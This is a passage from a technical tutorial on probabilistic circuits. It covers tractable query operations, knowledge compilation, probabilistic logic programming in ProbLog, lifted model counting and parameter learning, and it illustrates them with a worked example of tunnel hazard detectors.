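with $N_{T+1}(j) = 1$. This is already a circuit. Each product node combines one day's response with those of later days, so it is decomposable, and the inputs of each sum node all concern the same days, so it is smooth. Over 100 days there are $2^{100}$ possible sequences of states, but the circuit has only about 800 edges because all the paths into a state share one node.

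For three days without a response, the calculation starts on the last day:

| Day | $N_t(\text{on})$ | $N_t(\text{off})$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0025475 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.000153 | 0.264 |

The result is 0.999 × 0.000153 + 0.001 × 0.264, or about 4.2 × 10⁻⁴. This is about three times what it would be if the days were independent. If the technician had lost the record for day 2, we would set that day's response probabilities to 1 and run the same pass.

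The circuit is not deterministic because either state can produce silence, but we can make it deterministic by adding the hidden states as variables. We can then find the most likely sequence of states by replacing sums with maxima, which is the Viterbi algorithm. For three silent days, the most likely sequence is that the power was off throughout, with probability 0.60.

### Multiplying circuits

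Some queries involve two functions, such as a distribution and a constraint. To answer them in one pass, we first need a smooth and decomposable circuit for the product of the two functions. This circuit is easy to build if the circuits for the two functions are *compatible*, meaning that product nodes with the same scope split that scope in the same way in both circuits. A circuit that is compatible with itself is *structured-decomposable*. The HMM circuit is an example, because every product node separates one day from all later days.

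Vergari, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference*, show how to multiply compatible circuits $p$ and $q$. Two matching product nodes combine part by part:

$$(p_1 p_2)(q_1 q_2) = (p_1 q_1)(p_2 q_2).$$

Two sum nodes combine by multiplying out the brackets:

$$\Big(\sum_i \theta_i p_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j \theta'_j q_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} \theta_i \theta'_j\, (p_i q_j).$$

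The product of circuits $p$ and $q$ has at most about $|p| \times |q|$ edges. If one circuit separated $\{A, B\}$ from $\{C, D\}$ and the other separated $\{A, C\}$ from $\{B, D\}$, the first step of the multiplication would not work. In general, multiplying incompatible circuits is #P-hard, even if each one is deterministic and structured-decomposable.

Suppose there is a hazard and we want to know how often exactly one detector catches it. The constraint is $D_1 \neg D_2 + \neg D_1 D_2$, and the distribution given a hazard is the large bracket in the joint circuit above. Multiplying them gives four terms. The two with a power failure are zero because neither detector can catch anything. The other two are each 0.999 × 0.95 × 0.05, which add up to 0.0949. The product is itself a circuit, so we could also ask which detector caught the hazard.

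Expectations work the same way, since $\mathbb{E}_p[g] = \sum_x p(x)\, g(x)$ is the total of a product. Some functions $g$, such as decision trees and sums of single-variable terms, are compatible with every smooth and decomposable circuit. In Peharz's EEG example, if a decision tree predicted blood flow from the 20 readings and a circuit described their distribution, we could compute the tree's exact average prediction over the two missing readings.

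### Building complex queries from simple ones

Vergari and colleagues treat a complicated query as a chain of operations on circuits, each of which requires certain properties and preserves others. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much a distribution $q$ differs from $p$, is

$$\sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

A program can compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $p$ and $q$ by dividing $p$ by $q$, taking the logarithm, multiplying by $p$ and summing. The logarithm is the hard step because the logarithm of a sum is not usually a sum of logarithms. But in a deterministic sum only one term is non-zero, so we can take the logarithm of that term alone. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The computation is therefore tractable if $p$ and $q$ are compatible and deterministic.

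Exponentials are harder because the exponential of a product is neither a sum nor a product of exponentials, so even structured decomposability and determinism do not help. Vergari and colleagues also prove that powers, logarithms and exponentials are the only non-linear continuous functions that turn sums or products into sums or products.

They tested the approach on circuits learned from 20 datasets. On the largest reported circuit, for a DNA dataset, their general method computed a Kullback–Leibler divergence in 65 seconds, while a specialised program took 220 seconds. But the specialised program was faster on the smaller circuits, and it computed the DNA circuit's entropy in 0.027 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for the general method. The main benefit of the general method is that a researcher can get a correct algorithm for a new query without inventing one.

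Wang and colleagues extend this to queries that mix sums with maxima. Multiplication distributes over maxima as well as over sums, since $a \max(b, c) = \max(ab, ac)$ for non-negative numbers, so one general algorithm covers both. The difficulty lies in switching from one to the other. Marginal MAP requires such a switch because it asks for the likeliest values of some variables $x$ after summing out the rest:

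$$\arg\max_x \sum_y p(x, y).$$

This can differ from the most probable explanation. If the power failure rate were 0.0026, a power failure would be the more likely cause of a missed hazard, with 0.0026 against 0.0024935 inside the bracket. But the 0.0026 is split among four combinations of detector states. The largest share is 0.0023465, which is less than 0.0024935, so the most probable explanation would still have the power on.

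Marginal MAP needs more than ordinary determinism, because summing out variables can destroy determinism. The circuit $(X \wedge Y) \vee (X \wedge \neg Y)$ is deterministic, but summing out $Y$ leaves $X + X$. With all weights equal to 1, the right answer is 2, but replacing the remaining sum with a maximum gives 1. Wang and colleagues use this example to disprove an earlier claim about which circuits are safe for such queries. They show that marginal MAP takes linear time if, at each relevant sum node, any assignment to the variables being maximised makes at most one input nonzero. The circuit for the missed hazard meets this condition for $F$, but not for the detectors, because two faulty detectors are possible in both branches.

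Marginal MAP remains NP-hard in general on deterministic circuits. In the example of machines with faults in A, B or C, adding the type of machine as a variable makes the circuit deterministic. But finding the most likely fault then requires summing out the type, which is the original problem. The same construction works for any mixture.

The framework also covers causal questions. If $z$ contains all the common causes of a treatment $x$ and an outcome $y$, the distribution of $y$ when someone intervenes to set $x$ is $\sum_z p(z)\, p(y \mid x, z)$. Earlier algorithms computed this in quadratic time. Wang and colleagues reduce that to linear time on circuits that are deterministic with respect to both $z$ and the pair $(x, z)$. Their conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so a query that doesn't meet them could still be easy on a particular circuit.

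| Query | Sufficient properties | Time | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a complete assignment | None | Linear | – |
| Marginals, conditionals, means | Smooth, decomposable | Linear | #P-hard |
| Most probable explanation | Smooth, decomposable, deterministic | Linear | NP-hard without determinism |
| Entropy | Smooth, decomposable, deterministic | Linear | coNP-hard without determinism |
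| Product of two circuits, expectation of one under the other | Compatible | $\lvert p\rvert \times \lvert q\rvert$ | #P-hard |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Compatible, both deterministic | $\lvert p\rvert \times \lvert q\rvert$ | #P-hard without determinism |
| Marginal MAP | Smooth, decomposable, deterministic in the maximised variables | Linear | NP-hard, even with ordinary determinism and structured decomposability |
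| Exponential of a circuit | Only for sums of single-variable terms | Linear | #P-hard |

### Knowledge compilation and the older families

Researchers in logic were the first to discover most of these properties. In knowledge compilation, a program translates a formula once into a form that makes many later queries fast. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares the possible target languages by how small their circuits can be and which operations take polynomial time. The languages in the upper part of this table are all restricted circuits made of "and", "or" and literals. The lower part lists their numerical relatives.

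| Family | Restrictions | What they make fast |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable negation normal form (DNNF) | Decomposable | Finding and listing satisfying assignments |
| Deterministic DNNF (d-DNNF) | Decomposable, deterministic | Model counting |
| Free binary decision diagrams | As d-DNNF, and every "or" branches on one variable | No further queries on the map |
| Ordered binary decision diagrams | As above, with variables in a fixed order | Testing whether two formulas are equivalent |
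| Sentential decision diagrams | Structured-decomposable, with a stronger form of determinism | Combining formulas that share a hierarchy |
| Arithmetic circuits | Usually smooth, decomposable, deterministic | Marginals and most probable explanations |
| Sum-product networks | Smooth, decomposable | Marginals |
| Probabilistic sentential decision diagrams | As sentential decision diagrams, with probabilities | Marginals, most probable explanations, products |

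Each "or" in a sentential decision diagram has the form $(p_1 \wedge s_1) \vee \dots \vee (p_k \wedge s_k)$, where exactly one of the conditions $p_i$ is true in any assignment. If the conditions are always a variable and its negation, with the variables in a fixed order, the diagram is an ordered binary decision diagram. The circuit for the missed hazard fits this narrower form, because its only real choice is whether the power has failed.

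The counters described earlier produce such circuits almost as a by-product. Branching on a variable creates a deterministic sum node, splitting a formula into components creates a decomposable product node, and a cache hit reuses an existing node. A compiler only has to record these steps. For the tunnel with 100 detectors, the resulting circuit has a few hundred edges.

Replacing "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition turns a d-DNNF into an arithmetic circuit. The circuit represents a polynomial with one term for every complete assignment, which *Learning Arithmetic Circuits* (2012) credits to Darwiche (2003). In *Sum-Product Networks* (2012), Poon and Domingos dropped determinism, which is not needed to compute marginals. Circuits without determinism can be exponentially smaller, but they are harder to compile. Darwiche explains that a compiler can take all the constants for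 a deterministic circuit directly from the Bayesian network, but may have to search for new ones if the circuit is not deterministic. Researchers therefore usually design sum-product networks by hand or learn them from data.

Probabilistic sentential decision diagrams combine both traditions. An engineer first compiles a formula defining which assignments are possible into a circuit, then attaches probabilities to the circuit's "or" nodes. Darwiche gives the example of routes on a map, with one variable for each road segment. Most sets of segments do not form a connected route, and the circuit gives these a probability of exactly zero, whatever probabilities are later learned from data.

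Darwiche and Marquis advise choosing the least restrictive language that supports the operations an application needs, because each further restriction can make the circuit larger. d-DNNF is enough for computing a single probability. Ordered decision diagrams are better for checking whether two versions of a safety system fail under exactly the same conditions, since no deterministic polynomial-time equivalence test for d-DNNF was known when Darwiche and Marquis compared the languages.

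## Probabilistic logic programming

In probabilistic logic programming, an engineer lists chance events and the rules that connect them. Software then derives the formula that model counters and compilers take as input, so the engineer doesn't have to write it by hand.

### Facts, rules and queries

A program in Prolog, a language from the early 1970s, consists of facts and rules. A fact states that something is true, and a rule states that something is true if certain other things are. The user then asks whether a further statement follows. ProbLog extends Prolog with facts that hold only with a given probability. De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen introduced it in 2007, in *ProbLog*, and used it to look for links in biological networks. The two-detector example becomes:

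```
0.01::hazard.
0.001::power_failure.
0.95::works(D) :- detector(D).

detector(d1).
detector(d2).

catches(D) :- hazard, works(D), \+ power_failure.
caught :- catches(D).
missed :- hazard, \+ caught.

query(missed).
```

The number before `::` is a probability. The symbol `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `\+` means "not". A capital letter such as `D` stands for any object, so the third line gives each detector its own 0.95 chance of working. A detector catches a hazard if the hazard is present, the detector works and the power is on. The hazard counts as caught if any detector catches it, and as missed otherwise. To add a third detector, the engineer only needs to add the line `detector(d3).`

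ProbLog makes the closed-world assumption, treating every statement that does not follow from the program as false, so its rules mean something different than they would in ordinary logic. *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a program whose only rule is "$a$ if $b$". As a logical formula, the rule allows three of the four truth assignments to $a$ and $b$, but as a program it allows only the one in which both are false, because nothing makes $b$ true.

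The assumption is convenient but risky in a safety model, because a cause of failure that nobody wrote down gets probability zero. If the engineer forgets `\+ power_failure`, ProbLog returns 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, a result of the same model error as before.

### The distribution semantics

Sato, in *A Statistical Learning Method for Logic Programs with Distribution Semantics* (1995), gave such programs their standard meaning. A *total choice* $C$ settles which of the probabilistic facts are true. The rules $R$ then determine everything else, so each choice produces exactly one possible world. In ProbLog the facts are independent, and the probability of a query $q$ is the total probability of the choices from which it follows:

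$$P(q) = \sum_{C \,:\, C \cup R \,\models\, q} \ \prod_{f \in C} p_f \prod_{f \notin C} (1 - p_f).$$

After ProbLog replaces `D` with each detector, the detector program has four probabilistic facts and therefore 16 total choices. `missed` is true in five of them, the same five that satisfied the formula for the missed hazard, so the probability of `missed` is again 3.4975 × 10⁻⁵.

Sato's own definition is more general, because it allows any joint distribution over the facts. In one of his examples, two facts $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both true with probability 0.1, only $A_1$ is true with probability 0.3, only $A_2$ with probability 0.4, and neither with probability 0.2. The facts are not independent, since $A_1$ has probability 0.4 and $A_2$ has probability 0.5, and the product is 0.2 rather than 0.1. A ProbLog program can still describe them by making $A_1$ true with probability 0.4 and using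 two further independent facts to make $A_2$ true with probability 0.25 if $A_1$ holds and 2/3 if it does not. Sato and Kameya note in *Parameter Learning of Logic Programs for Symbolic-Statistical Modeling* that the semantics also covers hidden Markov models, Bayesian networks and probabilistic grammars.

### From a program to a number

Fierens and colleagues describe how their system, ProbLog2, computes a query's probability without trying every total choice.

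Inference begins with *grounding*, which replaces variables with actual objects. ProbLog2 works backwards from the query and the evidence, and keeps only the rules it meets while looking for proofs. In one example from the ProbLog2 paper, an alarm goes off after a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2), and each of two neighbours, John and Mary, hears it with probability 0.7 and then calls. If the question is whether there was a burglary, given that John called, ProbLog2 leaves out everything about Mary. The alarm goes off with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, so John calls with probability 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.196. The probability that there is a burglary and John calls is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so the probability of a burglary given his call is 0.07 / 0.196, or about 0.357.

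Grounding is the first step that can become intractable. A rule with three variables has a billion instances over 1,000 objects, and searching backwards from the query helps only if most of them are irrelevant. *Beyond the Grounding Bottleneck* (2019) therefore applies techniques from database query languages.

Next, ProbLog2 converts the ground rules into a formula. Without cycles this is easy. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement is true exactly when the body of at least one of its rules is true, so "if" becomes "if and only if":

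$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{catches}_i &\leftrightarrow H \wedge W_i \wedge \neg F, \\
\text{caught} &\leftrightarrow \text{catches}_1 \vee \text{catches}_2, \\
\text{missed} &\leftrightarrow H \wedge \neg \text{caught}.
\end{aligned}
$$

If we require `missed` to be true and substitute, we get $H \wedge (F \vee \neg W_1) \wedge (F \vee \neg W_2)$, the same formula that took some thought to work out earlier.

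This conversion, known as Clark's completion, goes wrong when statements support each other in a circle. Suppose two substations each have a generator that works with probability 0.9, and a cable that works with probability 0.8 lets either one power the other:

```
powered(a) :- generator(a).
powered(a) :- powered(b), cable.
powered(b) :- generator(b).
powered(b) :- powered(a), cable.
```

Substation $a$ has power with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.972. But if both generators fail and the cable works, the completed formula requires only that $a$ has power exactly when $b$ does. It therefore accepts a world in which each powers the other with no generator running. That world adds 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.008, so a model counter would return 0.980 for this probability, and the total weight of all worlds would be 1.008.

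ProbLog2 has to break such loops first. One of its two methods rewrites the rules with extra variables, and the other collects the proofs of each statement and removes the circular ones. In this example, replacing `powered(a)` in the last rule with `generator(a)` is enough. With either method, the formula typically grows with the number of loops, and a densely connected network has very many loops.

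*Beyond the Grounding Bottleneck* instead works forwards from the facts and attaches a formula to each statement. In the first round, $a$ has power if its generator works. In the second, it also has power if $b$'s generator and the cable work. The third round adds nothing, so the process stops, and the impossible world never appears.

Cycles are worth the extra work because they let a program define paths through a network. There is a path from $x$ to $y$ if a link joins them, or if a link leads from $x$ to some $z$ that has a path to $y$. Fierens and colleagues point out that first-order logic cannot express this definition in general, and neither can Markov logic, an alternative approach that attaches weights to first-order formulas.

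ProbLog2 gives each probabilistic fact the weight $p$ if true and $1-p$ if false, gives every other literal the weight 1, and compiles the formula into a circuit. Compilation is necessary because proofs overlap, so their probabilities cannot simply be added. Given a hazard and working power, each of the two detectors provides a proof of `caught` with probability 0.95, and the sum would be 1.9. The older language PRISM does add the probabilities of proofs, and so requires that at most one rule for a statement can apply at a time.

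The 2007 version of ProbLog compiled to binary decision diagrams, and ProbLog2 compiled to d-DNNF, which is less restricted. According to *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), ProbLog later moved to sentential decision diagrams. With any of these targets, the circuit can be exponentially larger than the formula, and the compiler may run out of memory before it finishes.

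### Same circuit, different arithmetic

Evaluating a circuit uses only a few properties of addition and multiplication: the order and grouping of terms do not matter, multiplication distributes over addition, and there are a 0 and a 1 that behave as usual. Any pair of operations $\oplus$ and $\otimes$ with these properties forms a commutative semiring, and the circuit can use it instead. Kimmig, Van den Broeck and De Raedt proposed this generalisation in 2017 under the name *algebraic model counting*:

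$$\mathrm{AMC}(\varphi, w) = \bigoplus_{\alpha \text{ satisfies } \varphi} \ \bigotimes_{\ell \in \alpha} w(\ell).$$

As *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) notes, probabilistic and fuzzy inference both become instances of this one sum. On the smoothed circuit for the missed hazard, different choices give:

| $\oplus$ | $\otimes$ | Weights | Result | Meaning |
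|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | × | Probabilities | 3.4975 × 10⁻⁵ | Probability of a miss |
| max | × | Probabilities | 2.4975 × 10⁻⁵ | Probability of the likeliest explanation |
| + | × | All 1 | 5 | Number of satisfying assignments |
| or | and | All true | True | A miss is possible |
| min | + | 1 for each fault, otherwise 0 | 1 | Fewest faults that can cause a miss |

The last row is useful to a safety engineer because it reveals a single point of failure, here the power supply.

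Gradients need pairs of numbers, a value and its derivative, which combine by the usual rules of calculus:

$$(a, a') \oplus (b, b') = (a + b,\ a' + b'), \qquad (a, a') \otimes (b, b') = (ab,\ a'b + ab').$$

To find the effect of the power failure rate, we give $F$ the weight (0.001, 1), $\neg F$ the weight (0.999, −1), and every other literal a derivative of 0. The branch with the power on has the value (0.0024975, −0.0025). Adding the power failure gives (0.0034975, 0.9975), and multiplying by the hazard gives (3.4975 × 10⁻⁵, 0.009975). The derivative, 0.009975, matches the sensitivity the backward pass found earlier. With many parameters, the backward pass takes much less computation than this method.

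The choice of semiring also affects which properties the circuit needs. Determinism prevents double counting, but double counting is harmless when $a \oplus a = a$, as with max, min and "or". Fierens and colleagues note that a circuit without determinism is therefore enough to find the most probable explanation, though no compiler specifically targets such circuits. This is consistent with the earlier example of the machine with a fault in A, B or C, where the circuit had hidden types and the right answer depended on adding the two probabilities for C. A compiled formula has no hidden variables to sum over.

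### Negation through cycles

The detector program uses "not" safely because `caught` never depends on `missed`. Suppose instead that two controllers, $a$ and $b$, share a system. Controller $a$ normally leads, but with probability 0.1 both restart, and then each takes the lead only if the other has not:

```
0.1::restart.
leads(a) :- \+ restart.
leads(a) :- restart, \+ leads(b).
leads(b) :- restart, \+ leads(a).
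```

After a restart, the rules are consistent with either $a$ or $b$ leading, so a total choice no longer determines a single world. The well-founded semantics, which ProbLog uses, leaves both statements undefined. Fierens and colleagues count a program as valid only if every total choice makes every statement either true or false. *smProbLog* (2023) explains that ProbLog2 looks for cycles through negation during grounding and rejects programs that contain them.

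Stable models let us keep such programs. A set of statements is a stable model if the rules derive exactly that set when we use it to decide which negations hold. Here, there are two stable models after a restart, one for each leader. *SMProbLog* (2021) and its 2023 successor divide the probability of a choice evenly among its stable models, so $a$ leads with probability 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. They apply this to argumentation, where arguments can attack each other in circles. To divide the probability, the 2021 system has to count each choice's stable models by enumerating them, which can take exponential time.

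The credal semantics does not divide the probability of a choice among its stable models. The lower probability of a query is the total probability of the choices for which every stable model makes the query true, and the upper probability is the total for which at least one does. Under this semantics, controller $a$ leads with a probability between 0.9 and 1. This seems the better option for a safety claim, because the program does not specify that the controllers win equally often, and the upper probability of a harmful event is a valid bound however often each one wins.

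Some rules have no stable model. For example, `alarm :- \+ alarm.` makes `alarm` true exactly when it is false, so there is no world to which the probability can be assigned. Such a rule is usually a mistake, and rejecting the program is probably the most helpful response.

### Lifted inference

Grounding treats every object separately, even when a program applies the same rules and probabilities to all of them. *Lifted inference* exploits this symmetry by counting how many objects are in each condition, not which ones.

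Take $n$ detectors and a rule that faults spread along links:

$$\forall x\, \forall y:\ \text{faulty}(x) \wedge \text{linked}(x, y) \rightarrow \text{faulty}(y).$$

If $k$ detectors are faulty, the rule forbids the $k(n-k)$ possible links from a faulty detector to a working one. All other links, including those from a detector to itself, may be present or absent. The number of satisfying assignments is therefore

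$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 2^{\,n^2 - k(n-k)}.$$

For two detectors, this is 16 + 16 + 16 = 48, out of 64 assignments. For 30 detectors, the grounded formula has 930 variables, but the sum has only 31 terms.

The same idea works for every sentence of the form "for all $x$ and $y$" that needs only two variables. Once we know the type of each object, such as faulty or working, each pair of objects is independent of all the others. Let $w_i$ be the weight of an object of type $i$, and $r_{ij}$ the total weight of the allowed relations between objects of types $i$ and $j$. With $p$ types, the weighted count is

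$$\sum_{k_1 + \dots + k_p = n} \binom{n}{k_1, \dots, k_p} \prod_i w_i^{k_i}\, r_{ii}^{k_i(k_i-1)/2} \prod_{i<j} r_{ij}^{k_i k_j}.$$

In the example, $w$ is 2 for both types, $r$ is 4 for two detectors of the same type, and $r$ is 2 for a faulty and a working one. The number of terms is at most $(n+1)^{p-1}$, which is polynomial in $n$ because the sentence fixes $p$. The argument fails with a third variable, because a rule such as "if $x$ is linked to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, then $x$ is linked to $z$" makes the pairs depend on each other.

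### Which sentences allow fast counting

A class of sentences is *domain-liftable* if, for every fixed sentence in it, an algorithm can compute the weighted count in time polynomial in the number of objects. The main results are:

| Sentences | Domain-liftable? |
|---|---|
| Two variables, with "for all" and "there exists" | Yes |
| The same, with counts such as "exactly three" | Yes |
| The same, with remainders such as "an even number" | Yes |
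| Two variables and counts, with one relation that puts the objects in order | Yes |
| Two variables, with two such orders | No |
| Three variables | No |

"No" means that some sentences in the class are #P₁-hard, so a fast algorithm for all of them is unlikely. #P₁ consists of the problems in #P whose only input is a number $n$, written as $n$ marks. Some sentences with three variables can still be easy.

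Sun, Klipfel and colleagues (2026) proved the result for remainders in *A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic*. In one of their examples, three coins each land heads with probability 2/3, and the probability of an odd number of heads is 14/27. Their algorithm adds one object at a time and records how many objects of each type have each number of links so far. It is also faster on ordinary counts. For networks in which every node has exactly three links, its time bound is $n^8$, while the best previous bound works out to $n^{20}$. With five links per node, two earlier programs got no further than 35 and 44 nodes within the 10,000-second limit, while the new one handled substantially larger networks.

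Models of sequences, such as a hidden Markov model in which each day follows the last, need an order on their objects. Defining an order in logic takes three variables, so Tóth, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains*, build it into the algorithm instead. They also show that counting with two orders is #P₁-hard, because two orders can describe a grid, and counting the ways to tile a grid is #P₁-hard under suitable rules. Counting is tractable again if the second order specifies only which object comes immediately after which.

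These algorithms are practical for some problems. Wang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Combinatorial Counting Problems with Weighted First-Order Model Counting*, translated 695 counting problems into first-order logic and solved 675 of them within 100 seconds per run. One problem was to count the ways to pick seven starters from a 15-member water polo team and make one of them goalie, of which there are 45,045.

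But real systems are rarely symmetric. Inference still runs in polynomial time if the user adds facts about single objects, such as which detectors are faulty, because these only divide the objects into more groups. Wang, Pu and colleagues note that this can fail for facts about arbitrary pairs of objects. A building's wiring diagram contains facts of this kind, so an engineer who has one may have to go back to a grounded formula.

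A circuit that accepted such evidence would be ideal, but for some sentences it has to be enormous. Meng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic*, consider a sentence that one can read as a rule for a team of $n$ people: everyone reviews someone's work, and someone reviews everyone's work, with self-review allowed. Counting the possible arrangements is easy:

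$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} (-1)^k \binom{n}{k} \big(2^{\,n-k} - 1\big)^n,$$

which is 9 − 2 = 7 for two people. Yet Meng and colleagues prove that every decomposable circuit for the grounded sentence has a size exponential in $n$. The arrangements with the fewest reviews are those in which everyone reviews exactly one person and has exactly one reviewer. One can extract a circuit for these from any decomposable circuit for the whole sentence with only polynomial growth, and such circuits were already known to need exponential size. Lifted inference can therefore deliver a count quickly in cases where no compact circuit exists to answer further questions.

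### Ordinary programs with random choices

Many engineers would rather write ordinary code than logical rules. Dice, which Holtzen, Van den Broeck and Millstein introduced in 2020, is a small language for such programs:

```
let hazard = flip 0.01 in
let power_failure = flip 0.001 in
let works1 = flip 0.95 in
let works2 = flip 0.95 in
hazard && (power_failure || (!works1 && !works2))
```

Dice also reduces inference to weighted model counting, using binary decision diagrams. It compiles each function once and reuses the result wherever the program calls that function, which helps with long programs that repeat the same steps. However, every variable must have finitely many values, and every loop must run for a fixed number of iterations. Later systems relax some of these restrictions. Genfer (2023), for example, represents distributions by generating functions, so it can handle counts with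 no upper limit.

Unbounded loops require different mathematics. Suppose a detector's self-test succeeds with probability 0.9, fails permanently with probability 0.01, and otherwise starts again. The probability $p$ of eventual success satisfies $p = 0.9 + 0.09p$, so it is 0.9/0.91, or about 0.989. Probabilistic model checkers, which analyse systems as Markov chains, solve such equations for every state. Salmani and Derkinderen show how to turn a Markov chain without cycles into an arithmetic circuit that computes the same probability, so engineers can use either kind of tool for loop-free programs. A circuit for the self-test can cover only a fixed number of attempts, but with ten the error is below 10⁻¹⁰.

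## Learning probabilistic circuits from data

So far, an engineer has supplied every number in the two-detector circuit. An algorithm can instead estimate the numbers from past records, and sometimes choose the graph as well. It usually does this by maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the weights that give those records the highest probability.

### Counting

In a deterministic circuit, each complete record takes a single path through the sum nodes. The best weight for a sum node's input is therefore the fraction of records reaching the node that continue to that input.

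Suppose a log covers 100,000 occasions, 1,000 of them with a hazard. The power had failed during 2 of the hazards, and each detector missed 50 of the other 998. The weights are 0.01 for a hazard, 0.002 for a power failure during a hazard, and 50/998, or about 0.0501, for a miss by a detector with power. The learned circuit gives a missed hazard the probability

$$0.01 \times (0.002 + 0.998 \times 0.0501^2) \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-5}.$$

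This is 29% too high, mostly because the power happened to fail twice when one failure was typical. There was also a 37% chance that the power wouldn't fail during any of the 1,000 hazards. In that case the weight would be zero, and the circuit would return about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, like the model of the engineer who forgot the power supply. Many programs add a small pseudocount to every count, which keeps the weights above zero but doesn't supply the missing information.

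The graph determines how much data is available to estimate each weight. This circuit has separate power failure rates for occasions with and without a hazard, so the 99,000 occasions without a hazard do not help estimate the rate that matters, which is the failure rate when there is one. An engineer who knows that power failures do not depend on hazards can make the circuit use one rate for both and estimate it from about 100 failures.

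### Expectation-maximisation

Without determinism, several inputs of a sum node can produce the same record, and we cannot tell from the data which one did. Expectation-maximisation (EM) divides each record among the possible inputs in proportion to their current probabilities, then counts as before.

This example uses the two equally common types of machine from earlier and starts from the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The first type has faults in A or C, and the second has faults in B or C. A repair log lists five faults in A, one in B and four in C, but not the type of each machine.

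1. **Divide the records.** The A faults belong to the first type and the B fault to the second. Each C fault counts half towards each type. The expected counts are 5 + 2 = 7 and 1 + 2 = 3.
2. **Update the weights.** The types get weights 0.7 and 0.3. The first type now has its fault in A with probability 5/7 and in C with probability 2/7. The second has it in B with probability 1/3 and in C with probability 2/3.

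The new model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, which match the log exactly. Larger circuits need many rounds. No round lowers the likelihood, but the process can settle on weights that are not the best possible.

In a deep circuit, the expected counts flow down from the output, which receives 1 for each record. A product node passes its whole flow to every input. A sum node $n$ divides its flow $F_x(n)$ for a record $x$ among its inputs $c$:

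$$F_x(n, c) = F_x(n)\, \frac{\theta_{n,c}\, p_c(x)}{p_n(x)}.$$

The backward pass that found the causes of a missed hazard also computes these flows. If $F(n,c)$ is the average flow over all records, the update is

$$\theta'_{n,c} = \frac{F(n,c)}{\sum_{c'} F(n,c')}.$$

In a deterministic circuit every flow is 0 or 1, so one round gives the normalised counts.

EM needs a starting point that distinguishes the hidden states. If both types of machine began with identical fault probabilities, EM would split each record evenly between them, and the two types would stay identical. Shao and Liu (2026) prove in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* that neither EM nor standard gradient methods can break this symmetry in exact arithmetic, though rounding errors can break it in practice.

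### Training on small batches

Full-batch EM has to process the entire dataset before each update, which is slow for millions of images. The older remedy estimates the flows from a small batch and moves each weight part of the way towards the result, with a step size $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\theta'_{n,c} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{n,c} + \alpha\, \frac{F(n,c)}{\sum_{c'} F(n,c')}.$$

*Lossless Compression with Probabilistic Circuits* (2021) used this rule for 100 passes through the data, then finished with 20 rounds of full-batch EM.

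Liu and Van den Broeck (2025), in an early version of *Rethinking Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning*, derive a different rule. They show that full-batch EM maximises a linear approximation of the log-likelihood, minus a penalty for changing the distribution. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new models, including their hidden variables. A batch contains less information than the full dataset, so they multiply the penalty by a factor $\gamma > 1$. With $\alpha = 1/\gamma$, the solution is

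$$\theta'_{n,c} \propto (1-\alpha)\, T(n)\, \theta_{n,c} + \alpha\, F(n,c),$$

where $T(n)$ is the probability that a sample drawn from the current model passes through node $n$. The method is called Anemone.

The weight for a power failure during a hazard shows the difference. Suppose its current value is 0.001, and a batch of 1,000 occasions contains only one hazard, where ten would be typical. The power was on. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the older rule cuts the weight to 0.0006 on the evidence of that one case. Here $T(n) = 0.01$, so Anemone cuts it only to

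$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.01 \times 0.001}{0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.001} \approx 0.00094.$$

Liu, Shao and Van den Broeck (2026), presenting the finished paper at the AISTATS conference, show that training on one batch under the older rule lowers the likelihood of earlier batches, while Anemone largely preserves it. Gradient methods such as Adam have a similar problem because they limit how far the weights move, but even a small change in the weights can change the distribution a lot. In the 2025 test on patches of small photographs, Anemone reached a higher likelihood than full-batch EM, the older rule and Adam after processing the same number of images.

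### How much data is enough?

Leland and Choi (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning*, prove how the data requirement grows with the number of weights, $S$. They assume binary variables and a true distribution that the circuit's graph can represent. For a deterministic circuit with a known graph, counting brings the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learned distribution $\hat P$ from the true $P$ below $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of records is at least

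$$\max\left(\frac{15\,S}{e\,\varepsilon},\ \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Once $\varepsilon$ is small enough, no algorithm can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. That factor is large. For 1,000 weights, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 95% confidence, the theorems show only that the number of records needed is between about 870 and 552,000.

These guarantees are weak for rare events. The divergence here, $\sum_x \hat P(x) \log(\hat P(x)/P(x))$, hardly penalises a learner for missing an improbable event. If the log contains no power failure during a hazard, the resulting zero weight adds only 0.01 × ln(1/0.999), or about 10⁻⁵. With $\hat P$ and $P$ swapped, the divergence would be infinite, and no finite amount of data could rule that out. Leland and Choi also bound the total variation distance, the largest error in the probability of any event, but a bound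 of 10⁻⁵ would require about 550 billion records even for the ten weights of the two-detector circuit. An engineer's time would be far better spent on separate tests of the power supply and the detectors.

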